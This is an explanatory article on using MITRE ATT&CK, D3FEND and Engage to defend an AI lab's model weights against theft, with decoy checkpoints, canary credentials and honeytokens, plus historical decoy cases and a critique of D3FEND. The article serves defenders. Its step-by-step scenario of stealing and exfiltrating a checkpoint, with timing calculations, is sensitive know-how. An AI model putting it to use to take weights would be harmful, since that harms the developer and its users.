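# MITRE D3FEND and MITRE Engage: choosing defences and planting decoys against the theft of AI model weights

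## What ATT&CK, D3FEND and Engage are, and how model weights get stolen

ATT&CK, D3FEND and Engage are public computer security references from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. ATT&CK catalogues what intruders do. D3FEND catalogues technical defences and links them to the entries in ATT&CK. Engage is a method for planning deception against an intruder, from a single false file to a whole false network. MITRE did not write them specifically for AI developers, but they suit a company whose most valuable possession is a set of files that a thief must find, read and take.

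Those files hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A checkpoint is a file or set of files that saves the weights as they stood at one point in training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, a thief would prefer the weights to any of a developer's other assets because they are the result of the expensive computing, data and research that went into training. To use them, a thief needs only some computing power and the model's architecture. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

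### ATT&CK

MITRE began ATT&CK in 2013 for an internal project on spotting intruders already inside Windows networks. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the catalogue's layers. A tactic is the intruder's reason for an action, such as getting passwords. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of it. A procedure is what a particular intruder did, including the tool and commands used.

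Tactics and techniques have identifiers so that companies can be sure they mean the same thing. Exfiltration, moving stolen data out of the victim's systems, is tactic TA0010. Sending the data to an online storage account is sub-technique T1567.002, one variety of technique T1567. Version 20, described in MITRE's October *Updates* (2026), has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems. The tactics have no fixed order, since an intruder may go back to stealing passwords several times in one operation.

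MITRE compiles ATT&CK mainly from public reports of real attacks. This keeps speculation out, but it also leaves gaps. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab that covers every entry in ATT&CK may therefore still be exposed to techniques that nobody has reported. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, and it has its own exfiltration tactic for the theft of AI artifacts.

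### D3FEND and Engage

D3FEND catalogues defensive techniques, called countermeasures, against the same intrusions. It connects each one to ATT&CK through the digital artifact (a file, a credential, a process, a stretch of network traffic) that attack and defence both act on. The US National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate funds the work, and a research centre operated by MITRE manages it. D3FEND lags somewhat behind ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *D3FEND Resources*, the March 2026 release uses version 18.1 of ATT&CK, so it predates the April change, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), that split the old tactic of evading defences into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". MITRE's *Data from Cloud Storage*, the D3FEND page on the technique a thief would use to read a checkpoint in the cloud, lists no digital artifact yet, so the usual route from that technique to a countermeasure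 is missing.

Engage is a framework for planning adversary engagement, which is the use of denial and deception to expose intruders, affect what they can do, or learn by watching them. It organises this planning in a matrix of goals, approaches and activities. MITRE launched Engage in 2022 to replace an earlier framework, Shield, whose toolset MITRE's chief scientist for Engage called too broad and not easy enough to apply. MITRE maintains Engage itself and offers the toolkit free for non-commercial use.

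D3FEND and Engage are only loosely counterparts. D3FEND is a reference list that a defender dealing with a stolen password can use to find measures that apply to passwords. With Engage, the defender starts from an aim, then decides what the intruder should come to believe and when the operation has to stop. A false file is a countermeasure in D3FEND, listed under "Deceive", while in Engage it is one part of a larger plan. MITRE's *A Practical Guide to Adversary Engagement* (2022) says, "It is not enough to deploy a decoy and declare success." The guide treats collecting system logs and finding something malicious in them as ordinary good practice, but counts planting false passwords and then searching the logs for anyone who tries them as engagement.

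### Denial, deception and decoys

Denial stops or hampers the intruder, for example by withdrawing a researcher's right to read a checkpoint. Deception shapes what the intruder believes, by showing false things (and some true ones) and hiding others. A lab that leaves a worthless checkpoint where a thief will look is using deception. The two work best together, because a false checkpoint is of little use when the real one sits next to it with the same permissions.

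A decoy, in the everyday sense of the word, is any false object placed so that an intruder will touch it or believe it. MITRE's *Key Terms* (2022), the glossary for Engage, uses the word more narrowly, for an imitation that draws the intruder away from the real thing. The other terms name kinds of decoy, or parts of one:

- A honeypot is a decoy system that has no legitimate use and that the defender watches.
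- A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data whose use raises an alert. MITRE's glossary stresses what it can reveal after a theft, such as whose data the thief took and how it got out.
- A canary credential is a honeytoken in the form of a key, password or access token.
- A beacon is code or a link in a file that contacts the defender when someone opens the file. (Security staff also use the word for malware that calls home to its owner, which is a different thing.)
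- A decoy checkpoint is a file set that looks like valuable model weights but is not, and the defender watches it for any read or copy.

Most of these are useful because legitimate users have no reason to touch them. Thousands of legitimate jobs may read a real checkpoint, so one more read means little, whereas any read of a decoy is suspicious. A backup program or a curious colleague can still set off an alert, and MITRE claims only that such activity "warrants a review".

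### Attacker classes and security levels

How much of this a lab needs depends on which attackers it faces. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same classes but extends the scheme from weights to research ideas.

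| Security level | Attacker class it should stop | Size of one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Lone professional hackers, groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with less money and much better access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
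| SL4 | OC4: leading cyber institutions, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: the same institutions, top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | The few most important operations of the most capable states |

The levels are cumulative. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations, but RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. RAND based the levels on literature and interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. It calls its lists of measures benchmarks, not a standard.

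SL3 matters for decoys because it is where RAND's benchmark first includes honeypots and where the table first includes insiders, in OC3. A lab at SL2 has therefore made no particular provision against theft by its own staff, although RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks at that level.

### An example lab

An invented AI developer has 600 research staff, one cluster of machines for training models and another for serving them to customers. Its final checkpoint is 1 terabyte (TB), consistent with RAND's description of frontier models as reaching terabytes. Its real checkpoints are stored in six places: the training cluster's file system, a long-term archive, a backup in another region, the fine-tuning team's store, the evaluation team's store, and the store that feeds the serving cluster. The lab follows RAND's SL2 benchmark on storage. It keeps weights on servers, never on laptops,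 and logs every read.

RAND lists 38 ways of attacking such a lab, in nine categories that range from password theft to armed break-in. The theft described below uses ordinary methods, and each step falls under an ATT&CK tactic.

1. The intruder compromises a workstation (Initial Access, then Execution). A researcher on the evaluation team installs a software package that someone has tampered with, and the intruder's code runs on her machine. This does not take a state. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, who were considering the theft of research ideas, rated software supply chain compromise and social engineering as feasible even for OC1. An alert at this point leaves the most time of all, though it may look like any of the week's other malware warnings.

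2. The intruder steals a token (Credential Access). The researcher has already logged in to cloud storage, and her workstation holds an access token, a string of characters that the storage service accepts as proof of who she is. The intruder copies it. The copying may leave no trace, but using the token from a strange address does. If a canary credential lies beside the real token and the intruder tries it, the lab hears of the break-in before anyone has touched a checkpoint.

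3. The intruder searches the storage (Discovery). The cloud provider has an ordinary command for listing what a store contains, and MITRE's *Cloud Storage Object Discovery* gives its misuse the identifier T1619. The stolen token can list all six locations and read one, the evaluation team's. A terabyte of files with a model's name on them is not hard to spot. An alert still comes in time here, but researchers list files all day, so the lab needs some reason to pick this listing out.

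4. The intruder reads the checkpoint (Collection, technique T1530). MITRE's *Multi-Platform Cloud Storage Exfiltration Behavior Chain* (2025) names the log entries to look for on Amazon's cloud: objects read or copied, a user taking on a new role, and then an unusual volume of data leaving for addresses outside the company. The read entries are available while the weights are still inside the lab. A read of a decoy checkpoint would show up in the same log, with no honest reads around it.

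5. The intruder stages the data (also Collection). The files go to a machine with a route to the internet, where the intruder compresses and encrypts them and cuts them into pieces. The intruder could also store each number in 4 bits where the lab used 16, which shrinks 1 TB to 250 gigabytes (GB) at some cost in quality. This is the last step at which the lab can still be sure of keeping everything, provided that somebody reads the alert and acts on it before the transfer begins.

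6. The intruder sends the data out (Exfiltration). The pieces travel to a rented storage account, the sub-technique on MITRE's *Exfiltration to Cloud Storage*. MITRE adds that intruders may limit the size of each transmission. Whether an alert comes in time now depends on the speed of the line.

That last dependence can be calculated, since a file of S bytes takes 8S/r seconds to cross a line that carries r bits per second. A 1 TB checkpoint takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, and a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits. Suppose the alert sounds as the transfer starts, and the engineer on call takes 45 minutes to cut the connection. On the slower line, the thief would have about a third of the checkpoint, and a model with most of its layers missing is of little use. On the faster line, the thief would have the whole checkpoint about half an hour before the connection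 was cut.

An intruder can try to avoid volume alarms by copying the weights slowly. At 50 GB a day, the same 1 TB checkpoint takes 20 days, which may keep the transfer below the alarm threshold but gives the lab more time to notice other signs of the intrusion. Defenders can also force a slower transfer by limiting the output rate. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes hardware-enforced limits of this kind, and a cap of 10 megabits per second would stretch the theft of 1 TB to more than nine days. Rate limits don't protect research ideas, because a thief can pass one on in a short conversation.

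A large checkpoint does not always take long to steal, however. If the lab's settings allow it, the intruder can skip the staging machine and have the storage service copy the checkpoint straight into an outside account with the same cloud provider. The data then moves over the provider's own network, and reading, staging and exfiltration become a single operation that may take minutes. An alert on the first read would then probably come too late for any response that needs a person, so the lab would have to catch the intruder earlier, at the token stage or during the search.

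## Decoy files in espionage cases from 1986 to the first honeynets

An intruder who has to search for valuable files may find false ones first. Clifford Stoll (1988), in *Stalking the Wily Hacker*, described how this worked against a spy who broke into computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory (LBL) in California. He retold the story the following year in a book, *The Cuckoo's Egg*. Lance Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, credits that book and a paper by Bill Cheswick with introducing the idea of the honeypot.

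### The Cuckoo's Egg

In August 1986 LBL's accounting program showed a 75-cent discrepancy because somebody had created an account without a billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, reported that someone at LBL had tried to break into one of its computers. The staff deleted the account, but somebody kept acting as a system manager and trying to alter the accounting records. Decoys therefore played no part in discovering the intruder, and Stoll used bait only later, for a different purpose.

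He and his colleagues decided to leave the intruder in place and watch him. They attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines and recorded nearly every session, keystroke by keystroke. Because this equipment sat outside the computer, the intruder could not find it even after he gave himself a system manager's powers. He checked who was logged on, disconnected if a system manager was there, and searched the staff's email for any hint that they had noticed him. The staff discussed him by telephone instead, and wrote a few false emails to reassure him. At the example lab, the intruder controls a researcher's workstation and can probably read whatever she reads, so a decoy's alert should not go to a mailbox or chat channel that she can open.

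LBL also needed a way to stop him. Alarms on the lines paged an operator when they detected the account names he had stolen. The operator could disconnect him if he began deleting files, or add noise to the line if he seemed to be downloading something sensitive. The noise looked like an ordinary network fault. An AI developer could get a similar effect by slowing an outgoing transfer, since a slow connection gives an intruder less reason to suspect discovery than a dead one.

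This containment had large gaps. Over ten months the staff watched him attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. LBL usually warned the owners, but Stoll asked whether staying open made the laboratory a party to the attacks. He argued for staying open because LBL could not be sure of getting rid of the man. Changing every password on the network's hundreds of machines was nearly impossible, and the intruder was patient. On one system he hid some programs and came back almost a year later to use them, after the managers had patched the original hole. Shutting him out of LBL would also have ended the trace while leaving him other ways into the military network.

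An AI developer has much less freedom to watch an intruder for this long. LBL did no classified research, and its scientists published their work anyway. The example lab cannot let an intruder browse its real storage for ten months, because a single complete read of a checkpoint is enough to steal the weights.

### The invented SDI files

The trace led from LBL to a telephone port in Oakland, and from there to a defence contractor in Virginia whose modems let callers dial out again. When the contractor tightened access to the modems, the intruder reached LBL by other links, which were traced to universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe and a public dial-up modem in another German city. The trace stalled there because the intruder seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes, and the telephone technicians needed a longer call to trace it to an individual telephone.

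Stoll knew what might keep the hacker connected, because the printouts showed him searching for words such as "nuclear", "norad" and "sdi" (the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme). Stoll's group wrote false memos, full of government jargon, about how computers would support SDI research, and left them on an obscure LBL machine. The book calls the invented project SDInet.

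The files had to be long to keep the intruder connected. At 1,200 bits per second, a common modem speed then, a page of 2,000 characters took about 17 seconds to arrive, so an hour of continuous text came to around 200 pages. A couple of short memos would have kept him on no longer than his usual calls. The files also had to be plausible, since he could hang up at the first page that looked wrong.

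The intruder came across the decoy files one day while going through LBL's machines and spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians enough time to complete the trace. This is one call by one man, but it links the bait to the result unusually directly, because the technicians had lacked only time.

Stoll had set the files' permissions so that only their owner and a system manager could open them, and he had put alarms on them. The permissions kept curious colleagues from setting off the alarms but let in the intruder, who had stolen system-manager privileges. The example lab would have to adapt this, because its intruder's token can read only one storage location. If the lab restricted a decoy checkpoint as tightly as Stoll restricted his memos, the storage service would refuse the read, and the lab would learn of the attempt only if it also logged refused reads.

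The false files also contained a mailing list and form letters offering further documents by post from a secretary Stoll's group had invented. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to her, asking to join the mailing list and receive certain classified information. The writer had presumably learned of her from the files, directly or through someone else. Stoll concluded that information had passed from Germany to a contact in America, which the recordings of the intruder's sessions could not have revealed. C-SPAN's *The Cuckoo's Egg*, a page on a 1989 interview with Stoll, identifies the intruder as Markus Hess, who sold the stolen information to the Soviet Union and was later indicted.

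All of this depended on people who were ready to respond at any hour. When an alarm came at 4:00 in the morning, Stoll was out of bed by 4:02, logged in to several computers and talking to the FBI, while telephone technicians in Germany waited for the signal. By comparison, the engineer on call at the example lab took 45 minutes to cut a connection. LBL had to keep this up for nearly a year without funding for such a long investigation, and its staff were constantly tempted to drop it. Several of the agencies they approached found the problem interesting but thought it was somebody else's responsibility.

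### Berferd

Cheswick, who looked after an internet gateway at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, used a password file as bait. On 7 January 1991 an intruder who thought he had found a famous hole in the gateway's mail program tried to use it to get a copy of the password file. Cheswick recounts in *An Evening with Berferd* that he sent the man one, then led him on for several months to trace him and learn his techniques.

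Stoll's decoy memos covered the subject his intruder cared about. Cheswick did not need to know what his intruder was after, because someone who tries a security hole and asks for passwords is clearly going to try using them next. The same reasoning applies to a canary credential left beside a real access token.

Cheswick also built what he called a "Jail" in which to watch the man. It used chroot, a Unix command that confines a program to one directory and presents that directory as the whole disk. Someone inside can run commands and delete files without reaching the rest of the machine. On many Unix systems, however, a person who gains full administrator rights inside the jail can break out, so a defender needs a second barrier outside or has to keep watching.

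Other administrators tried similar tricks without publishing them at the time. Stephen Berry (2003), in *Re*, told a security mailing list about a flawed web script that intruders were using to read password files. About six years earlier, he had replaced it with an imitation that returned a false file. He made the administrator's password a dictionary word so that it would be easy to crack. Berry mentioned this only because someone on the list had asked whether anyone had tried it.

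Stoll's remarks suggest that the early record is incomplete. He observed that few people are willing to write about their own troubles, and thought his intruder probably differed from others only in that somebody had noticed, monitored and documented him. Only five sites contacted LBL about the hundreds of attempted log-ins. Administrators had little to publish if an intruder recognised the bait and left, and if the intruder never found it, they may not have known that anyone had broken in. The published successes therefore don't show how often decoys worked.

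### The Honeynet Project

Stoll and Cheswick improvised after an intruder had appeared, whereas the Honeynet Project, a volunteer group that Spitzner started in 1999, set up its false systems in advance. It connected honeypots to the internet, let intruders break in, recorded what they did and published the results. The project aimed mainly to learn about intruders' tools, tactics and motives, and only secondarily to protect any particular organisation.

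A honeynet records whoever turns up, so its record is less selective than a memoir of one successful chase. The record is still biased, because a machine of no value on the open internet mostly attracts people who scan many addresses for something easy to break into. A spy who wants one company's model weights has little reason to visit it.

The project divided its technical rules into data control, meaning containment, and data capture, meaning monitoring, and gave control priority. The main danger was that an intruder would use the false system to attack someone else, as Stoll's intruder had used LBL. A gateway between the honeynet and the internet therefore let connections in freely but limited those going out. The designers accepted the small risk to others of allowing some outgoing connections, because an intruder who cannot download his tools soon suspects something or loses interest.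 A false training server inside the example lab may also have some route out, but it should have none to the six locations that hold the real checkpoints.

Monitoring had also become harder since Stoll's day because intruders had started encrypting their sessions, so a recorder on the line captured only scrambled text. The project therefore hid software on the honeypot that read the keystrokes after decryption and sent them to another machine. This gave up a major advantage of Stoll's printers, since an intruder with full control of the honeypot might find the software.

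### Honeytokens

On 20 February 2003 Spitzner argued on an intrusion-detection mailing list that people had paid too much attention to honeypots as deception and too little to their use as alarms. He wrote that other tools might produce 5,000 alerts a day, while a honeypot in the same organisation might produce five or ten, most of them worth acting on. He offered these figures as an illustration and cited no measurements.

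The next day a reader, Augusto Paes de Barros (2003), asked in *RES* why the idea should stop at whole computers and networks. He suggested false accounts and documents as well, and called them "honeytokens". He meant information that should never cross the network, so anyone who detected it there would know something was wrong. Spitzner (2003) replied within hours, in *Re*, that he had never thought of this, and proposed giving the false items obvious signatures for detection software to look for.

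People were planting decoy files before the word "honeytoken" existed. Spitzner soon wrote an article, published by Symantec, that listed Stoll's files among the early examples, along with the false towns and roads that map-makers are said to have added to expose copying. Beacons were also already in use. In an exchange that Paes de Barros quoted, the security specialist Pete Herzog said he had helped put links in office documents that fetched an image from a small private web server whenever someone opened the file. The server then logged the time and the machine's address.

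The new name, honeytoken, made it easier to see how small a decoy could be. In *Honeytokens*, a Slashdot reader, martyros, passed on one of Spitzner's examples, a hospital record for an invented patient called John F. Kennedy. Again the bait suits its target, in this case an employee who snoops on famous people. It also costs almost nothing and needs no jail, because there is no false computer to take over. A honeytoken can alert a defender, but it cannot hold an intruder's attention for long or reveal much about his methods, and containing him requires other measures.

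Paes de Barros thought that the people responsible for intrusion detection should choose and place honeytokens, because they know their own company's systems and procedures, and he recommended past incidents as a starting point. At the example lab, those people would also need the evaluation team's help, since someone outside the team might not know what its researchers call their checkpoints or where they leave old ones. This is a drawback if the lab also worries about its own staff, because a honeytoken won't catch anyone who knows where it is.

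## How D3FEND links a countermeasure to an attack technique

In D3FEND, Stoll's invented SDI memos would count as Decoy Files. The Decoy File entry lists attack techniques that such a file may help against. Software generates this list from the digital artifacts that connect D3FEND to ATT&CK.

### The artifact in the middle

D3FEND is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes (kinds of thing) with named relations between them. MITRE writes it in OWL, a standard language that lets software draw conclusions from those classes and relations. The vocabulary has separate parts for attack techniques, countermeasures and digital artifacts. MITRE's *Digital Artifact* defines an artifact broadly, as an information-bearing object that belongs to a digital computer system or works with one.

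*Toward a Knowledge Graph of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (Kaloroumakis and Smith, 2021) describes the practical difficulty that led to the artifacts. The researchers wanted a catalogue precise enough to tell a buyer how a security product works, and they drew mostly on US patents because vendors' marketing explained too little. Neither text-sorting software nor top-down design gave them usable categories. They then reviewed patents using a list of ten questions. This took too long, but they noticed that the type of data a product takes in was important to understanding how it works. So they built a separate catalogue of those inputs and linked both attacks and defences to it.

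Artifacts form a hierarchy. Configuration File is one kind of File, System Configuration File is a narrower kind, and Service Configuration File, which includes the settings of a background service on Linux, is narrower still. A countermeasure that applies to files in general therefore also appears under narrower kinds of file. For example, MITRE's results for Web Script File include Content Modification, which D3FEND attaches to File.

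The relations have a hierarchy too. "Reads" is a narrower form of "accesses". On the defensive side, "monitors" comes under "detects", "strengthens" under "hardens", and "spoofs" under "deceives with". Relations that begin with "may" describe things that happen in some attacks of a given type but not all. For example, according to MITRE, an intruder who takes passwords from a password store "may invoke" the operation of reading a file.

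### One inference in full

Suppose the example lab's intruder, whose stolen token can read only one of the six storage locations, tries to give the researcher's account wider rights. ATT&CK calls this Account Manipulation (T1098). One of D3FEND's countermeasures is Agent Authentication, which means checking the identity of a person or program before letting it in. The results that MITRE publishes for this countermeasure give the following chain:

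1. Account Manipulation modifies a User Account.
2. Agent Authentication strengthens a User Account.
3. The attack and the defence act on the same artifact, so D3FEND relates Agent Authentication to Account Manipulation.
4. Agent Authentication serves the tactic Harden, so it appears as a way of hardening the lab against that attack.

The same results list Account Manipulation twice, once as a way of keeping access and once as a way of gaining wider rights. Valid Accounts, the misuse of a real user's account, appears under four tactics. Counting rows therefore overstates how many attack techniques a countermeasure is relevant to.

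D3FEND also relates a countermeasure to an attack when the attack acts on one type of artifact and the countermeasure acts on a broader type that includes it. For example, Steal Application Access Token (T1528) accesses an Access Token, which is a kind of Credential. Multi-factor Authentication (asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) uses a Credential, so D3FEND relates it to T1528.

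The simplified query below shows how to find such countermeasures. It is in SPARQL, the standard language for searching graphs of this sort, and omits the opening lines that define its abbreviations.

```
SELECT ?countermeasure ?relation ?artifact WHERE {
  d3f:T1528 d3f:accesses ?target .
  ?target rdfs:subClassOf* ?artifact .
  ?artifact rdfs:subClassOf* d3f:DigitalArtifact .
  ?countermeasure rdfs:subClassOf* d3f:DefensiveTechnique .
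  ?countermeasure ?relation ?artifact .
}
```

The first line inside the brackets finds what the token thief accesses. The second moves up from there to every broader class, and its asterisk allows any number of steps, including none. The next two lines restrict the search to artifacts and countermeasures, and the last finds each countermeasure with any relation to one of those artifacts. A search for Access Token alone would find Token-based Authentication, which D3FEND links directly to that artifact, but would miss Multi-factor Authentication.

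D3FEND's graph can include decoys through the relation "spoofs", which D3FEND defines as creating a fake instance of an artifact. A decoy token is then linked to the same artifact as the theft of a real one, and MITRE's *Decoy Object* lists Steal Application Access Token among the related attacks. But the decoy protects nothing if the intruder ignores it and takes the real token.

A defence that shares an artifact with an attack technique may not protect against that attack in practice, because D3FEND links kinds of things, not particular systems. It records that a theft of this type accesses some access token and that multi-factor authentication uses some credential, but the token and the credential may belong to different systems. The graph would show the same link even if the lab required multi-factor authentication only on its payroll system.

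### The seven tactics

D3FEND groups its countermeasures by tactic, meaning the defender's manoeuvre. Kaloroumakis and Smith named five, and MITRE added Model in October 2022 and Restore in October 2023. At the example lab, the tactics might look like this:

- Model: list the six places that hold real checkpoints and everyone who can read them.
- Harden: require a second proof of identity at login.
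- Detect: watch the storage logs for unusual reads.
- Isolate: stop the training cluster from sending data to outside addresses.
- Deceive: leave a decoy checkpoint where an intruder will look.
- Evict: cancel the stolen token and remove the intruder's code from the workstation.
- Restore: issue new credentials to the researcher and rebuild her machine.

D3FEND's tactics follow a rough order, since hardening ideally comes before a break-in and a defender must detect an intruder before evicting him. But each countermeasure has only one place in the tree. Decoy files are listed under Deceive, even though the lab mainly wants them to raise an alert, so a team that reviews only its Detect entries will overlook them.

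### The Deceive branch

MITRE's *Deceive* describes the tactic as a way to "advertise, entice, and allow potential attackers access to an observed or controlled environment". That description fits a honeynet better than a honeytoken, which need not give access to anything. The Deceive branch has 11 entries, including three under Decoy Environment and six under Decoy Object.

| Countermeasure | Identifier | MITRE's definition | Possible use at the example lab |
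|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy Environment | D3-DE | "hosts and networks for the purposes of deceiving an attacker" | A false training cluster |
| Integrated Honeynet | D3-IHN | "setting decoys in a production environment to entice interaction from attackers" | False machines inside the real cluster |
| Connected Honeynet | D3-CHN | A decoy on the company network that imitates some functions "without exposing full access to a production system" | A false model server that staff machines can reach |
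| Standalone Honeynet | D3-SHN | An environment for "attracting attackers and eliciting their behaviors", with no connection to production systems | An imitation of the lab on a separate network |
| Decoy Object | D3-DO | An object "created and deployed for the purposes of deceiving attackers" | Any of the six items below |
| Decoy File | D3-DF | "A file created for the purposes of deceiving an adversary" | A decoy checkpoint |
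| Decoy Network Resource | D3-DNR | A network resource that the defender deploys "for the purposes of deceiving an adversary" | A false shared drive |
| Decoy Persona | D3-DP | A false online identity, set up to "misdirect, deceive, and or interact with adversaries" | An invented researcher with a public profile |
| Decoy Public Release | D3-DPR | "Issuing publicly released media to deceive adversaries" | A published document that mentions an invented project |
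| Decoy Session Token | D3-DST | An authentication token that the defender makes "for the purposes of deceiving an adversary" | A false storage token on a workstation |
| Decoy User Credential | D3-DUC | "A Credential created for the purpose of deceiving an adversary" | A false username and password in a settings file |

The definitions are short and several are nearly circular, but the longer articles behind them are more useful. MITRE's *Decoy File* article suggests altering a false file's dates, size, owner and checksum (a short code computed from its contents) to make it more credible. Its example is a table of false usernames and passwords, which the defender monitors for any access.

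MITRE's *Decoy User Credential* requires more work. The defender needs both a rule that detects any use of the false credential and a larger decoy environment, kept up to date, where the credential gives access to something being monitored. A false password that opens nothing can still trigger an alert when the intruder tries it, but the intruder then learns that it doesn't work.

Some of D3FEND's names differ from everyday usage. MITRE gives "honeypot" as a synonym for a whole Decoy Environment, and "lure" for any Decoy Object. A canary credential may fall under Decoy User Credential if it is a password, or Decoy Session Token if it is a token. D3FEND has no entry for false model weights. A decoy checkpoint falls under Decoy File, as does a one-line text file containing a password, so the entry gives little help with making a terabyte of false weights convincing.

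### From the 2021 beta to version 1.6.0

MITRE introduced D3FEND as a beta in June 2021, with funding from the NSA. According to SecurityWeek, the NSA said that D3FEND would let security staff tailor their defences to specific threats. The software already generated links to ATT&CK, but some were spurious or redundant. MITRE's *D3FEND UI Change Log* records that in January 2023 MITRE removed some of these links and corrected an error in the relation "accesses" that had caused faulty reasoning.

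MITRE released version 1.0.0 on 20 December 2024 and announced it the next month. The graph had tripled in size since the beta and covered identity and access control, industrial equipment and source code hardening in more detail (MITRE, 2025). MITRE also promised more predictable updates, which matter to anyone who builds software on the ontology.

Much of the growth since then has been in areas that an AI developer can ignore, such as vehicles, spacecraft and industrial control systems. However, version 1.3.0, in December 2025, added techniques from ATLAS. Version 1.5.0, on 31 July 2026, moved D3FEND from ATT&CK 18.1 to 19.0, so D3FEND now lags ATT&CK by one version. Version 1.6.0, on 31 August 2026, mostly revised the spacecraft material and corrected errors. The change log records no new Deceive technique since version 1.0.

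### CAD and the NIST mapping

D3FEND 1.0 came with a diagramming tool called CAD, for Cyber Attack-Defense. A user drags boxes onto a canvas, gives each one a D3FEND class and draws relations between them. Right-clicking a box brings up the attacks, defences or weaknesses that D3FEND infers for it. The example lab could draw the workstation, the token and the evaluation team's store, then look up defences related to the token. This works only if the user has chosen the right class, because a token labelled as a File will get the defences for files.

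MITRE has since added a tab for SPARQL queries and a check that highlights relations the ontology does not define. Users can also enter their own estimates of each attack's impact and likelihood and view them on a risk chart. CAD makes diagrams easy to share, which calls for care because a diagram that marks the lab's decoys would be useful to a thief. MITRE also offers an extractor that picks out ATT&CK techniques from text, such as a written incident report, and suggests countermeasures.

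Auditors usually work from a list of required controls instead. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a widely used list as Special Publication 800-53, and D3FEND has included a mapping to its fifth revision since October 2022. MITRE says the mapping is meant to help users move between the two. The lab's compliance staff can look up a control to find related technical measures, and its engineers can look up a measure to find related controls. An auditor would still want evidence that a matched measure is in place and does what the control requires.

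### What a link leaves open

MITRE says in its D3FEND FAQ that D3FEND does not prescribe countermeasures, prioritise them or describe their effectiveness. In the same FAQ, MITRE calls the inferred links "fundamentally generalizations".

The links can be very general. The Decoy Object page lists more than 70 related attack entries, counting repeats, under 11 tactics. One is Data Encrypted for Impact, the technique behind ransomware. This link makes some sense, because a program that encrypts a decoy file will trigger an alert. Another is Rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence, where the value of a decoy is harder to see. The list omits Data from Cloud Storage, which has no artifact yet, although a decoy checkpoint would be an obvious countermeasure to it. An empty result may mean only that nobody has entered the connection yet.

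A link also doesn't show that a countermeasure is enough. D3FEND links Multi-factor Authentication to T1528, but it would not have stopped the lab's intruder, who copied a researcher's token after she had logged in. *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (2022) makes a similar point about a separate mapping from NIST's controls directly to ATT&CK. That mapping cannot show whether a control stops a technique fully or partly, or whether it works only in combination with other controls.

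D3FEND's entries also leave out cost. Decoy File and Decoy User Credential may both appear against the same attack, although the second needs an environment that somebody must maintain. An entry doesn't prove that anyone uses the countermeasure, because Kaloroumakis and Smith included methods whether or not anyone had put them into practice. They cited an estimate that 40% of patented US inventions go unused. Products under one entry can also differ a great deal. For a technique that checks whether a running program's code has changed, they found tools ranging from software on users' machines to compilers, which turn source code into a form a computer can run.

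D3FEND excludes defences that don't act on a digital artifact, such as staff training. It does cover a strong-password policy, because that changes the settings of real systems. MITRE's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings* lists user training without a matching countermeasure. The break-in at the example lab began when a researcher installed a tampered package, so a plan drawn only from D3FEND would leave out training that might have helped.

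### Criticism of the ontology

Oliveira, Engelberg and colleagues, in *Boosting D3FEND*, compared D3FEND with a more general model of security concepts. They found that D3FEND lacked some concepts, used single terms for several different ideas and had too few constraints, which let software reject nonsensical entries, such as one that is both an attack technique and a file. They proposed a partial redesign but, according to *Towards a foundational ontology of cybersecurity* (2024), did not work out how D3FEND could connect to other ontologies.

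MITRE's change log contains no direct reply to the paper, but later releases dealt with problems of this kind. In October 2024 MITRE began a major reorganisation of the core classes. Version 1.0 included core classes meant to connect D3FEND to broader ontologies, and in March 2026 MITRE declared that the core classes could not overlap. It is unclear whether the paper prompted any of these changes.

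These criticisms concern the vocabulary, and improving it would not show whether the linked countermeasures stop the attacks. Other researchers have still started to rely on the links. *ISADM* (2025), for example, proposes a method of threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) that uses D3FEND's artifacts to get from expected attacks to possible defences. This suggests that people find the links convenient, but it is weak evidence that they are correct.

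MITRE suggests a way for users to gather some of the missing evidence. A buyer can look up the countermeasures a product claims to provide, find the attack techniques that D3FEND relates to them, and try those attacks on the product. In the example lab, the lab's own testers would copy a researcher's token, use it from an outside address and see whether multi-factor authentication makes any difference.

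## Applying D3FEND to model training and serving systems

Before the example lab can test any countermeasures, it has to work out which ones apply to its own machines. Its security team can use D3FEND's lookups for this, but has to decide what to look up and judge the results.

### From a list of assets to a list of gaps

1. List the assets. These include everything a thief might touch on the way to the weights: workstations, access tokens, accounts, the six storage locations, checkpoints, training jobs, model servers and internet connections. Logs belong here too. According to MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), intruders can find credentials in container logs, among the parameters of deployment commands. (A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, and labs often run training jobs in them.)

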